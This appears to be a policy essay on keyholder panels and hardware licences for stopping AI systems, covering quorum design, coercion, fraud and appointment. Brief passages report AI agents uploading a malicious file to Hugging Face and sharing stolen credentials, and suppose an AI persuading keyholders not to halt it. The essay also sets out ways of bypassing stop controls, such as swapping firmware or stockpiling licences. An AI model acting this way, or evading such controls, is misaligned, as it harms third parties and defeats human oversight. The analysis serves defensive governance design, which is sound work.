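*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes firmware, the low-level software on a chip, that would halt the chip when its licence ran out. One example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or almost seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. To limit the damage if a regulator's private key leaked, Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, sign each licence. Petrie also thinks chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one.

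With nine regulators, the two-thirds rule would require six signatures to renew a licence, so four refusals would halt the chip. If each regulator independently had a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance of having at least six corrupt regulators, enough to keep a dangerous system running, would be about one in 870,000. The chance of having at least four, enough to halt a safe system, would be about one in 1,600. The rule therefore protects much better against missed stops than against wrongful ones, as long as chip owners cannot get around it.

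Chip owners might stockpile licences, which would keep their chips running after regulators stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggested that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before granting more. A more serious weakness is that the chip stores the regulators' public key in its firmware, and the chipmaker signs the firmware. Anyone with the chipmaker's signing key could install a version that accepted licences from someone else. One company could then bypass all nine regulators, so firmware updates need a quorum at least as strong as the one for licences.

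### Rules that lapse: the flexHEG scheme

A later proposal puts the updates themselves under joint control. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described a tamper-resistant processor, called a flexHEG, that would monitor an AI chip and enforce rules on its use. The device would accept new rules only if a sufficient number of named parties had approved them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked out how those parties, called approvers, might share power:

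1. The approvers are major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer builds their public keys into each device.
2. All approvers must sign any change to the rules.
3. Each set of rules lapses after a fixed period, for example three months.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones.
5. If nobody extends them, the device locks down or falls back to a more restrictive set of basic rules.

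Unanimity prevents a majority of states from ganging up on one, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it relies on. But it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules are. If a newly discovered danger made it necessary to ban some kind of system, a single approver could veto the ban. The others could only respond by letting the existing rules lapse, which could take up to three months and would halt safe systems along with the dangerous ones. The scheme is therefore a poor substitute for an emergency stop command.

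Aarne and Petrie also considered letting a k-of-n vote change the rules, perhaps with more votes for some states and a few for multinational companies. They expected major states to insist on enough votes to block a change, which they put at n − k. The correct number is n − k + 1, because a change opposed by only n − k votes could still get the k votes it needs. They also noted that a state could divide its votes among several representatives but would have an incentive to make them vote together. Seven representatives of one state could therefore act as a bloc, as could seven employees of one company.

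### Mutual vetoes between blocs of states

The rule for extensions determines who can shut down everyone's chips by doing nothing. With three approvers, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to extend the rules | Approvers needed to make them lapse | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Three | One approver secretly keeps old rules in force for its own chips |
| Two of three | Two | Two approvers threaten a shutdown to win concessions from the third |
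| All three | One | One approver threatens everyone else with a shutdown |

The threat would be most credible from a state that had found a way to exempt its own chips from the rules, since a shutdown would then hurt only its rivals. Letting a single approver extend the rules removes this threat but lets that approver bypass later restrictions. All three might agree on stricter rules after discovering a risk, and one might then quietly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Devices that had received only the extension could not detect the newer rules and would fail to stop when they should. Aarne and Petrie suggested making each approver's signing device number its signatures, so that it could not approve two conflicting sets of rules.

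Aarne and Petrie also considered accepting the vetoes instead of trying to remove them. AI development could affect everyone, so arguably it should continue only while every major bloc of states consents. The veto might cover only chips used for research and development, while chips running existing services would fall back to basic rules that kept those services going. A wrongful stop would then delay research without cutting off hospitals or businesses. But they expected the basic rules to be very difficult to build into early devices, and major states would probably not accept an indefinite halt to their most advanced research.

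Hardware could enforce a mutual veto without signatures. If two blocs of states did not trust each other's chips, each could build its own security processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock down if the results differed. Neither bloc could use a hidden flaw in its own processor to evade the rules, but either could halt the device by making its processor give a wrong answer.

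Giving each state a veto over new restrictions lets the state most willing to take risks block a needed stop, whereas a veto over continued operation lets the most cautious or hostile state force a wrongful one. Petrie and Aarne's design allows different kinds of update to require different approvers, so a simple majority could impose a temporary restriction on one dangerous type of system while permanent changes still required everyone's consent.

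## Coercion and deception of keyholders

Threats or false information may lead an honest keyholder to sign a wrongful order or fail to sign a necessary one. In reply to ICANN's 2014 consultation, Moonesamy, the crypto officer from Mauritius, mentioned that someone at a public discussion outside ICANN had asked whether the root key's threat model (the set of attacks its designers planned for) took coercion into account. Moonesamy left ICANN to address the question if it considered coercion a problem.

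The main published procedures still don't address coercion of keyholders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers three disasters: failure to produce signatures in time, disclosure of the root key, and loss of access to it. Staff have instructions for when crypto officers are unavailable, but none for when someone forces an officer to take part. PTI's key management policy doesn't mention coercion either, although ICANN may have confidential plans.

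In 2010, a member of an engineers' mailing list worried that a state might kidnap or murder officers on their way to a ceremony. The closest ICANN's side came to an answer was a reply from Joe Abley, who helped build the signing infrastructure. He said ICANN could drill open the deposit boxes as a last resort and would do so in public. Drilling would keep an attacker from blocking a signature, but it would not stop an attacker from forcing one.

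Kolkman thought in 2014 that only adversaries "of movie plot proportion" could threaten the root key, but expected that to change as more came to depend on the key. Stop keys might attract such adversaries sooner, since halting a major AI system could be worth billions to a rival company or state.

Keyholders could face four kinds of pressure:

- Violence or threats: an attacker harms or threatens the keyholder or someone close to them.
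- Legal compulsion: a state uses arrest, a court order or the seizure of equipment.
- Bribery or blackmail: someone offers a reward or threatens to reveal a secret.
- False information: someone misleads the keyholder about what an order does or whether it is needed.

A keyholder under threat knows that something is wrong and may be able to raise an alarm. A deceived keyholder sees no reason to.

### Violence and threats

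Cryptocurrency owners are a useful comparison because anyone who controls their keys can move their money at once. The industry calls using force to get the keys a wrench attack. CertiK (2026), a security company, verified 52 such attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. The 52 included 20 home invasions, 16 kidnappings and one murder. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counted 72 for all of 2025. The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2025) gives two other counts for that year, about 70 by the researcher Jameson Lopp and about 60 by the analytics firm TRM Labs. These counts probably all miss many attacks, because victims often don't report them.

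France accounts for the whole increase in 2026. CertiK's count there rose from 10 to 33, while its count for the rest of the world fell from 29 to 19. The French interior minister gave a higher count of 77 incidents, up from 45 a year earlier. CertiK suggests that leaks of personal data have made French victims easier to find, since criminals can combine leaked records with social media to learn where someone lives and who their relatives are.

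An appointing body can't use these numbers to estimate how likely an attack on a stop key holder would be. A robber can spend stolen cryptocurrency but has no obvious way to profit from a halted AI, except by demanding a ransom or betting against the operator's shares. The methods used in these attacks are more informative. Attackers often threaten the owner's spouse, parent or child, who is usually less prepared than the owner. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) mentions the kidnapping of a French mother and child in April. Anyone appointing keyholders should therefore offer protection to their households too.

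The best defence is to make each credential useless on its own. A kidnapper who took a crypto officer's metal key would still have to enter the guarded building and obtain two more officers' cards. A stop key that can sign remotely lacks this protection, because an attacker could force its holder to sign at home within minutes. Only the need for other signatures would then prevent a wrongful stop, so keyholders should live in different places and avoid travelling together.

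CertiK also recommends delaying large transfers so that victims or their colleagues have time to cancel them. A similar delay on stop commands would make them too slow for an emergency, but a delay on restarts would do less harm.

### Arrests and court orders

Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, divided its signing key among several servers, but all of them ran under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, Zhaojun. In May 2023, Chinese police took him from his home. The team then discovered that the people who operated the servers no longer had access, according to its statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023).

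The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reported that police had also taken Zhaojun's computers, phones and hardware wallets. Zhaojun's sister let the team use the CEO's home computer, and they kept the project running for a while with credentials stored on it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* reported that an unknown party moved $130 million out of the project in July. Police also detained the sister, and Multichain closed.

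A single arrest disabled a system that nominally divided control among several parties, and the police didn't need anyone's signature. As with the Ronin bridge, a list of signers would not have shown the weakness. An appointing body should ask who pays for each keyholder's server, who can reset the password, and what would happen if that person disappeared.

Treating all the keyholders within a government's reach as a bloc can limit that government's power over the panel. Under a four-of-seven rule, a government can have up to three keyholders within its reach without being able to order or block a stop alone, but under a three-of-seven or five-of-seven rule it can have only two. Travel matters too, because if all seven met at a conference, the host government could detain a quorum.

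Even when keyholders are spread across several countries, the hardware may all be in one. Hawker (2025) pointed out in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* that ICANN's contract with PTI prohibits PTI from operating outside the United States, which keeps both root key facilities there. Similarly, the government of the country where AI chips are located can cut their power even if foreign keyholders object. Those keyholders could still halt a system that the government wanted to keep running, provided that officials couldn't block the order or tamper with the chips.

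Some legal orders are legitimate, such as a court's ruling that a stop was unlawful. Keyholders need to know before an emergency which courts they must obey. They should also have to tell the rest of the panel about any order they receive, unless the law forbids it.

### Bribery and blackmail

Background checks can reveal a keyholder's debts and past crimes, but not problems that arise later. People with legitimate access sometimes sell it. CertiK reports that French authorities accused a tax employee of selling confidential information about cryptocurrency investors to criminal networks.

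With a quorum, a briber has to approach several people, any of whom might report the offer. If each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, a briber can approach three people without a report about 34 percent of the time, and five people about 17 percent of the time. Making offers easier to report therefore protects the whole panel. But a blackmailed keyholder has a strong reason to stay silent, especially if reporting the blackmail means losing the position and its income. The appointing body could suspend the key, bring in a reserve and keep paying the keyholder while it investigates.

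### False information

In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. They had broken into the systems of the company that supplied Bybit's signing software. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that a transfer needed at least three signers, and that the attackers changed what those signers saw. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, employees approved what looked like a routine transfer to the right destination.

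The signers could have caught the fraud. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they didn't verify the full details on their hardware devices. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) concludes that the signers probably relied on a single display, and recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer.

A quorum gives little protection against deception when all the keyholders rely on the same source of information. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of falsifying any one source. If seven keyholders share a source, the attacker has a 5 percent chance of misleading the three needed for a quorum. If each has a separate source, and falsifying one doesn't make falsifying another more likely, the chance falls to 0.38 percent, the same as for three corrupt keyholders out of seven.

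A stop key holder has to check both what an order will do and whether the facts justify it. A second device can show what the order will do, but the facts may all come from the operator's logs. An intruder could fake signs of an escape to provoke a stop, or fake normal activity to prevent one. Each keyholder could therefore record the evidence behind a signature, and the panel could require at least two independent sources before a long halt, though a short emergency pause might have to rely on one source.

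Attackers can also deceive keyholders long before an order takes effect. In April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform where two of five "Security Council" members could approve any action. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the thieves induced two members to unwittingly sign transactions that handed over control of the platform. Such transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely. They took effect weeks after the members had approved them, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026). An attacker could similarly get stop key holders to sign an order that looked like a drill, then use it later. Stop commands should therefore expire within minutes, and drills should use separate keys that cannot halt a real system.

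### Persuasion by AI

Keyholders might also face a very persuasive argument for doing the wrong thing, possibly from the AI system they are supposed to halt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, chatted with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again.

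Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did on a 100-point scale. AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In a fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

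The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and participants mostly could not tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. When the researchers limited AI to messages of about 50 words at human writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That fading would help little in an emergency, when a keyholder needs to be misled for only a few minutes.

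The experiments did not test whether an AI system could talk keyholders out of halting it, so the claim that it could is an inference. The experts in these experiments were the persuaders, and their targets were paid online volunteers with little at stake. Keyholders would have training, evidence and a reason to be suspicious. AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. But the worry is reasonable, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems could sway the people who audit them.

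Simple precautions are therefore worthwhile. Keyholders should not converse with the system during an emergency. If its explanation matters, an investigator could send it written questions and pass on short answers, although the experiment suggests it would still be about as persuasive as a skilled debater. Keyholders should also avoid using the operator's models to summarize the evidence. Writing down the grounds for a halt in advance would make it harder for anyone, human or AI, to talk keyholders out of halting the system.

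### Named or secret keyholders

ICANN publishes its representatives' names, and some have received much wider publicity. In 2010, the University of Bath's *Bath entrepreneur holds key to internet security* described Paul Kane as the key holder for Western Europe. That July, Jorge Amodio proposed on the engineers' mailing list that ICANN remove a share holder who Amodio thought had used the role for self-promotion.

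Kletnieks replied that the list had to be public so that anyone could check that no single organization held all the keys. Kletnieks also thought obscure keyholders would be easier to coerce unnoticed than prominent ones. This is plausible for an abduction, because journalists and colleagues would ask where a well-known person had gone. It is less convincing for a threat against a keyholder's child, because the threat can remain secret however famous the parent is.

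CertiK, by contrast, warns that a public identity once helped to build trust but can now make someone a target. The French attacks support this, although the victims' addresses and apparent wealth probably mattered more than their names. Keeping keyholders' identities secret would protect them better against ordinary criminals than against an intelligence service or anyone at the appointing body willing to leak the list. It would also prevent the public from checking the keyholders for conflicts of interest.

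For most seats, it is better to publish names, countries and professional ties but keep home addresses, travel plans and key locations secret. A few reserves could remain unnamed if an outside auditor checked their independence. These reserves could replace named keyholders whom an attacker had threatened or abducted.

### Duress signals

CertiK advises families at risk to agree on emergency code words and regular check-ins. A stop key could include a similar alarm by giving its holder two PINs, one for ordinary use and one for use under threat. Both would appear to produce a valid signature, but the system would ignore the signature made with the second PIN and quietly alert the other keyholders. IANA requires its representatives to immediately report anything that may have compromised their credentials, but their listed duties don't include a duress signal.

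The signal works only if the attacker can't tell the two PINs apart. An attacker who holds a hostage until the AI halts will notice that it is still running, so the keyholder needs a believable excuse, such as that other signatures are still missing. A duress PIN also doesn't help if someone prevents the keyholder from signing at all. Check-ins can reveal this, and a reserve keyholder can take over after a missed one. The rule should not automatically require fewer signatures when keyholders are missing, because an attacker could then abduct some of them and need to control fewer of the rest.

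### Forcing a stop and preventing one

A competitor, an extortionist or a hostile state might want to force a stop. The system's operator, criminals who use it or a government that relies on it might want to prevent one. The table shows how many of seven keyholders an attacker would have to coerce if all the others resisted.

| Rule | To force a stop | To prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command signed by any three | 3 | 5 |
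| Stop command signed by any five | 5 | 3 |
| Licence renewed by any three | 5 | 3 |
| Licence renewed by any five | 3 | 5 |

Preventing a stop command is easier than it looks from the numbers. An attacker who wants to force a stop must get a valid signature from each keyholder, but one who wants to prevent a stop may only need to jam a phone or detain someone for a few hours. A forced stop is also immediately obvious, and the panel can reverse it once the keyholders are safe. Both points are reasons to set a fairly low quorum for stop commands.

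A low quorum would still let an attacker halt a major system by coercing a few people. The panel could limit the damage by allowing any three of seven keyholders to order a 12-hour pause and requiring four to extend it. An attacker who controlled three keyholders could then cause only one short interruption, if the rules barred the same three from ordering another. An attacker who wanted to prevent the initial pause would have to coerce five.

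## Reaching enough keyholders in time

Keyholders can be unavailable even without an attack, because people sleep, travel, fall ill and lose keys. A root key ceremony can usually wait for them, but an AI emergency may leave only minutes to reach them.

### Months and minutes

ICANN starts planning each root key ceremony six months ahead. At the ceremony of April 30, 2026, it produced the signatures for the quarter beginning in July and kept the next day free as a backup, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026). Even if the ceremony had failed on both days, staff would have had two months to try again.

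The break-in at Hugging Face moved much faster. On July 11, OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious file to the platform and 29 minutes later were sharing live credentials taken from it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI now wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it allows staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, a pause would come an hour after the activity.

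OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if paged staff don't answer. In an August 31 letter, the company told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

Reaching people faster would not have removed most of the delay that summer. Casar (2026), one of the two members, wrote in a reply to OpenAI that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the tests continued both times. A further alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover its agents' role. OpenAI did not shut down the family of models mainly responsible until July 23, and it found one more version running on July 29. Outside keyholders could have acted sooner only if someone had told them about the earlier alerts.

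### The jammed safe and the pandemic

ICANN's schedule came under strain twice in early 2020. On February 11, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to replace the lock on a safe. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, by the president of PTI (Davies, 2020), recounts that a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. Staff worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late, but the delay did no harm because the signatures were not needed until April.

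The pandemic was a bigger problem, because it kept people in many countries at home at once. ICANN had scheduled the next ceremony for April 23 in Culpeper. Without new signatures, computers that check DNSSEC would have begun rejecting genuine answers in July, causing widespread failures. A week before the ceremony, ICANN's board approved four options, set out in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020):

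| Option | Who would take part | When ICANN would move to the next option | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At least three crypto officers from any country, in Culpeper | If attendance looked doubtful | President of PTI |
| B | The three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States | If they could not meet by May 8 | President of ICANN |
| C | Staff in the Los Angeles area, with no crypto officers in the room | If staff could not hold the ceremony by June 19 | ICANN's board |
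| D | Nobody, because ICANN would stop signing the root | | |

Option B required all three officers to attend, so it would have failed if any one of them was absent. It would be impossible with the members of November 2026, because only one of the 14 crypto officers is now listed under the United States. A panel spread across many countries is harder for one government to control, but it is also harder to assemble when borders close. Davies called the worldwide spread of roles "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a crisis.

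Option D would have required network operators around the world to turn off their DNSSEC checks at short notice. Some would probably have missed the message, so ICANN expected a high risk of outages.

ICANN chose option C. Four of the seven El Segundo officers sent their deposit-box keys to four staff members in Los Angeles, who acted for them. Three keys were enough, so one was spare. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* described how the officers wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags, which stayed closed until the ceremony so that each officer could check the bag on screen. The seven people in the room were all staff. The officers watched online and could interrupt, and the outside auditor also watched remotely.

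Staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so no ceremony would be needed before February 2021. ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them a quarter at a time. The board later extended the emergency arrangements, according to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies*.

### Objections from network operators

Davies had presented the plan in March on a mailing list for people who run domain name servers. Staff could reach the cards without the officers present, either by using keys the officers sent or by drilling open their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials in the officers' absence "will shatter confidence in TCR model". In a second message, Myasoedov accepted that ICANN might have no choice, but still saw the representatives as the only source of confidence.

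Davies answered that trust should not depend on them alone, because an outside firm audits the ceremonies and anyone can watch the recordings and inspect the software and logs. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Lansing (2020) thought the problem was mainly perception. Drilling a safe looks bad regardless of the other safeguards, but Lansing thought it might still be the most practical solution.

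Another participant asked whether three representatives might be willing to come after all. Davies replied that some had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or employer rules, while others could not get a flight. Moonesamy, the officer from Mauritius, confirmed that the country where he lived had suspended flights abroad.

Davies was right that outsiders could still detect misuse. But because the officers could not attend, they could no longer prevent it, and their power returned to the operator. An officer watching by video can object but, unlike one in the room, cannot refuse to hand over a card. Refusing to post a key would not have helped much either, because staff could have drilled the box.

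This caused no conflict in 2020, because the officers and ICANN both wanted the signatures. ICANN also consulted the officers, who cooperated. But ICANN's executives and board decided when to use the exception, and an internal committee had rewritten the practice statement just 17 days before the ceremony to allow it. The exception is now permanent. Under IANA's current disaster procedure, staff who cannot postpone a ceremony may use keys that officers have sent ahead or drill open the boxes on camera.

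### The cryptographers' election

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for seven posts. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and all three parts were required so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, so the association could not decrypt the result. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's statement explaining what happened.

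The association started a new election at once. According to heise online's *WTF*, it lowered the quorum to two of three and promised a clear procedure for looking after keys, and Yung resigned as a trustee. Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem* quotes Ben Adida, who created the voting system, as saying that managing secret keys was the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers".

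The new quorum gave up the original protection against two trustees colluding. A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, proposed requiring three of five trustees instead, which would have kept that protection and failed less often. If each trustee has a 5 percent chance of losing a key, a three-of-three quorum fails 14 percent of the time, two of three fails 0.7 percent of the time, and three of five fails 0.1 percent of the time.

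The association could repeat its vote with a month's delay, but a panel that discovered a lost stop key during an emergency would not have time to start over.

### How many keyholders will answer

Suppose each of seven keyholders independently has an 80 percent chance of responding within the time an emergency allows. With a quorum of three, the panel misses the stop if two or fewer respond:

- nobody responds: 0.2⁷ = 0.001 percent
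- exactly one responds: 7 × 0.8 × 0.2⁶ = 0.036 percent
- exactly two respond: 21 × 0.8² × 0.2⁵ = 0.430 percent

The total risk of failure is about 0.5 percent. With a quorum of five, the panel also fails when only three or four respond, and the risk rises to 15 percent. The table compares these results with the risk of collusion among seven independent keyholders who are each 5 percent likely to be corrupt.

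| Quorum | Stop missed if each is 80% likely to respond | Stop missed if each is 95% likely to respond | Corrupt group can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.5% | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 15% | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

The missed-stop figures are the chance of failure in each emergency, whereas the collusion figure is the chance that the panel contains a corrupt quorum. Over ten emergencies, a five-of-seven panel whose members each respond 80 percent of the time would have about an 80 percent chance of missing at least one stop.

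Suppose the panel will face one real emergency, and a corrupt quorum would certainly use its power. Requiring three keyholders then causes less expected harm than requiring five, unless a wrongful stop is nearly 40 times as harmful as a missed one. The choice between three and four is closer, particularly if three of the keyholders form a bloc.

Time zones make high quorums harder to reach. A panel might have nine keyholders, three in each of three time zones eight hours apart. Suppose the three on duty are each 95 percent likely to respond, and the six off duty are each 40 percent likely. The panel then reaches a quorum of five only about 72 percent of the time, even though 5.25 keyholders respond on average. It reaches a quorum of four about 92 percent of the time and a quorum of three about 99 percent.

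Requiring agreement across classes makes it even harder to reach enough keyholders in time. If a stop needs majorities in two of the three classes, the panel succeeds 67 percent of the time when each class has one keyholder in every time zone. The success rate is 58 percent if each class is concentrated in a single zone, and 38 percent if each class is spread out but the labs refuse to sign. A cross-class rule is unsuitable for an urgent stop unless most keyholders can respond at any hour.

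All these figures are too optimistic if absences happen together, as they did in 2020. A 2 percent chance that a communications failure cuts off everyone would raise the risk of not reaching three of seven keyholders from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent. Adding people who rely on the same phone network would not help, so each keyholder needs a second means of contact that does not depend on it.

### Offices, deputies and rotas

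The most direct way to raise the response rate is to have institutions with always-staffed offices hold the keys. If each of seven such offices answered 95 percent of the time, a five-of-seven panel would miss 0.38 percent of stops instead of 15 percent. With nine such offices, the cross-class rule would succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time, or 98.6 percent if the labs refused to sign.

Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. If each has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one is. Each office should therefore require two people to approve a signature, which roughly doubles the staff. Governments already run emergency centres, but independent parties would probably need money to set them up.

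Giving each keyholder a deputy is safer than lowering the threshold to three of seven. Suppose each of the seven deputies is also 80 percent likely to respond, regardless of whether the keyholder does. At least one of each pair then responds 96 percent of the time, and a five-of-seven panel misses 0.2 percent of stops. Either member of a pair could misuse its key, so the chance that a corrupt group can order a stop rises from 0.0006 to 0.016 percent. Both the risk of a missed stop and the risk of a corrupt one are still lower than for three of seven without deputies. The machine must count only one signature per pair, and each deputy should live and work in a different place from the keyholder. ICANN's stand-ins in 2020 all worked for the operator, which a stop key scheme should avoid.

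A rota guarantees that certain people are awake and near their keys. If the nine-person panel grew to 15, with five on duty at a time, it would reach a quorum of five 99.8 percent of the time instead of 72 percent. The chance of a corrupt quorum would rise from 0.003 to 0.06 percent because there would be more potential accomplices. Keyholders would also have to accept limits on their free time.

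These response rates are of little use until someone measures them. The appointing body could hold an unannounced drill every month, at varying hours, and replace anyone who missed three in a year. A keyholder who normally answers 95 percent of calls would have about a 2 percent chance of being replaced in a given year. One who answers 80 percent would have a 44 percent chance, so it could take several years to identify a moderately unreliable keyholder. Drills would also reveal lost keys and outdated phone numbers.

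### A low quorum for a short pause

A short pause that a low quorum can order limits the damage from coercion and gives the panel time to reach more keyholders. If any three of seven can order the pause, the panel will fail to do so in only 0.5 percent of emergencies. If each keyholder is 98 percent likely to respond before the pause ends, the chance of failing to gather the five needed to extend it is only about 0.03 percent. Requiring five signatures at the outset would fail 15 percent of the time.

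The pause must be long enough for everyone to come on duty. With three eight-hour shifts, about half of 12-hour pauses would end before the third group started work. A 24-hour pause would include every group's shift, but a false alarm would cause a longer interruption. A cross-class rule suits the extension better than the first pause, because by then the panel has had time to reach people in each class and examine the evidence.

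An automatic monitor could pause the system even earlier, as soon as it detected a severe problem. Keyholders would then only have to decide whether to keep the system paused. But the monitor might belong to the operator or miss the problem, so keyholders would still need a way to order a pause themselves.

### When absence causes the halt

Under an expiring licence, the missed-stop figures in the table give the chance that too few keyholders renew it and the system halts. If five of seven keyholders had to renew the licence every day, and each was 80 percent likely to respond, the system would halt by accident about 54 times a year. With a quorum of three, it would halt less than twice a year.

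Keyholders can reduce accidental halts by renewing licences early. If each licence lasted three days and they tried to renew it daily, the system would halt only after three failures in a row. With a quorum of five, that would happen about once a year if each day's absences were independent. But a dangerous system could run for up to three days after the keyholders refused to renew.

The root key's signatures expire like a licence, and the July 2020 deadline gave ICANN a strong reason to proceed without outsiders in the room. An AI operator facing a lapse would have a similar reason to ask for an exception. If its staff could renew the licence whenever keyholders were absent, the operator would benefit from making keyholders hard to reach. Signing nine months of licences in advance would be just as dangerous, because a refusal to renew could then take months to have any effect. Reserve keyholders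 from outside the company should therefore handle emergency renewals, and each renewal should last only a few days.

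## Who appoints keyholders and what makes them legitimate

Conflict-of-interest rules, cross-class quorums and outside reserves all depend on an appointing body that applies them honestly. The choice of that body also affects whether a halt lasts, because an operator's staff, its customers and foreign governments will try harder to get around a halt if they think the wrong people ordered it.

### Standards of legitimacy

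*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A panel of keyholders could be legitimate in one sense but not the other. The public might trust a famous panel that the operator had packed with friends, or distrust a careful panel it had never heard of.

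Legitimacy gives people a reason to comply with a decision even when they dislike it. An operator that obeys only the halts it agrees with has not accepted the panel's authority.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which make rules for many countries without being a government. They propose a standard with three parts:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
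- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, no feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits, and its conduct matches its declared procedures and goals.
- Outsiders can get the information they need to judge the institution, and can challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

They don't think the consent of states is enough, because many states are undemocratic and democracies tend to disregard foreigners' interests. They also don't require a worldwide vote, because there is no global public or set of institutions that would make one meaningful. Both points apply to AI. The halt of Anthropic's models in June 2026 affected customers in many countries, but only one government took part in the decision.

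Holding keyholders accountable takes standards for them to meet, information about what they did, and someone able to penalize them. It also matters who can penalize them. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the World Bank was highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors, and that kind of accountability could entrench its faults. Keyholders who answered only to the operator would have the same problem.

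In research on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open decision-making process. For stop keys, output is the hardest of the three to judge because a panel might serve for ten years without facing a real emergency. The public would therefore have to judge the keyholders' legitimacy mostly by who chose them and how.

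### Six ways to appoint keyholders

| Route | Who has a say | Procedure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator selects | Only the company that the keys restrain | Fast, but outsiders see little of it | Competent people who are unlikely to defy the operator |
| Constituencies nominate | Groups with a seat, such as labs, users and researchers | Open, if the choice of groups is open | Varied loyalties, but nominees may take instructions |
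| A government appoints | One country's voters, indirectly | Can include public hearings | Legal backing, but political pressure |
| Voters elect | Whoever has a vote | Visible to everyone, but slow | Well-known or well-funded candidates |
| Sitting members choose successors | Nobody outside the panel | Private, and hard for the operator to influence | Continuity, but also shared blind spots |
| A lottery decides | Nobody, though everyone in the pool has an equal chance | Hard to rig if the draw is public | Depends on the quality of the pool |

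Letting the operator choose the keyholders, as ICANN does, fails the input test for stop keys because the keys exist to restrain the operator. ICANN also keeps information about rejected candidates secret, which prevents the kind of outside challenge that Buchanan and Keohane want.

Letting constituencies nominate keyholders shifts the dispute to which groups deserve a seat. An industry could create several friendly associations and request a seat for each. Nominees may also see themselves as delegates who must do what their group wants, in which case nominees from the same group would act as a bloc.

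A government can give keyholders legal protection that no private body can offer, but a later government may not respect it. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the US Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. Sharing the appointments among several governments would reduce this risk.

When sitting members choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, the operator can't replace people it dislikes. But the operator may have picked the founding members, who will probably choose people who think as they do. Its first choices could therefore shape the panel long after it gave up its formal role.

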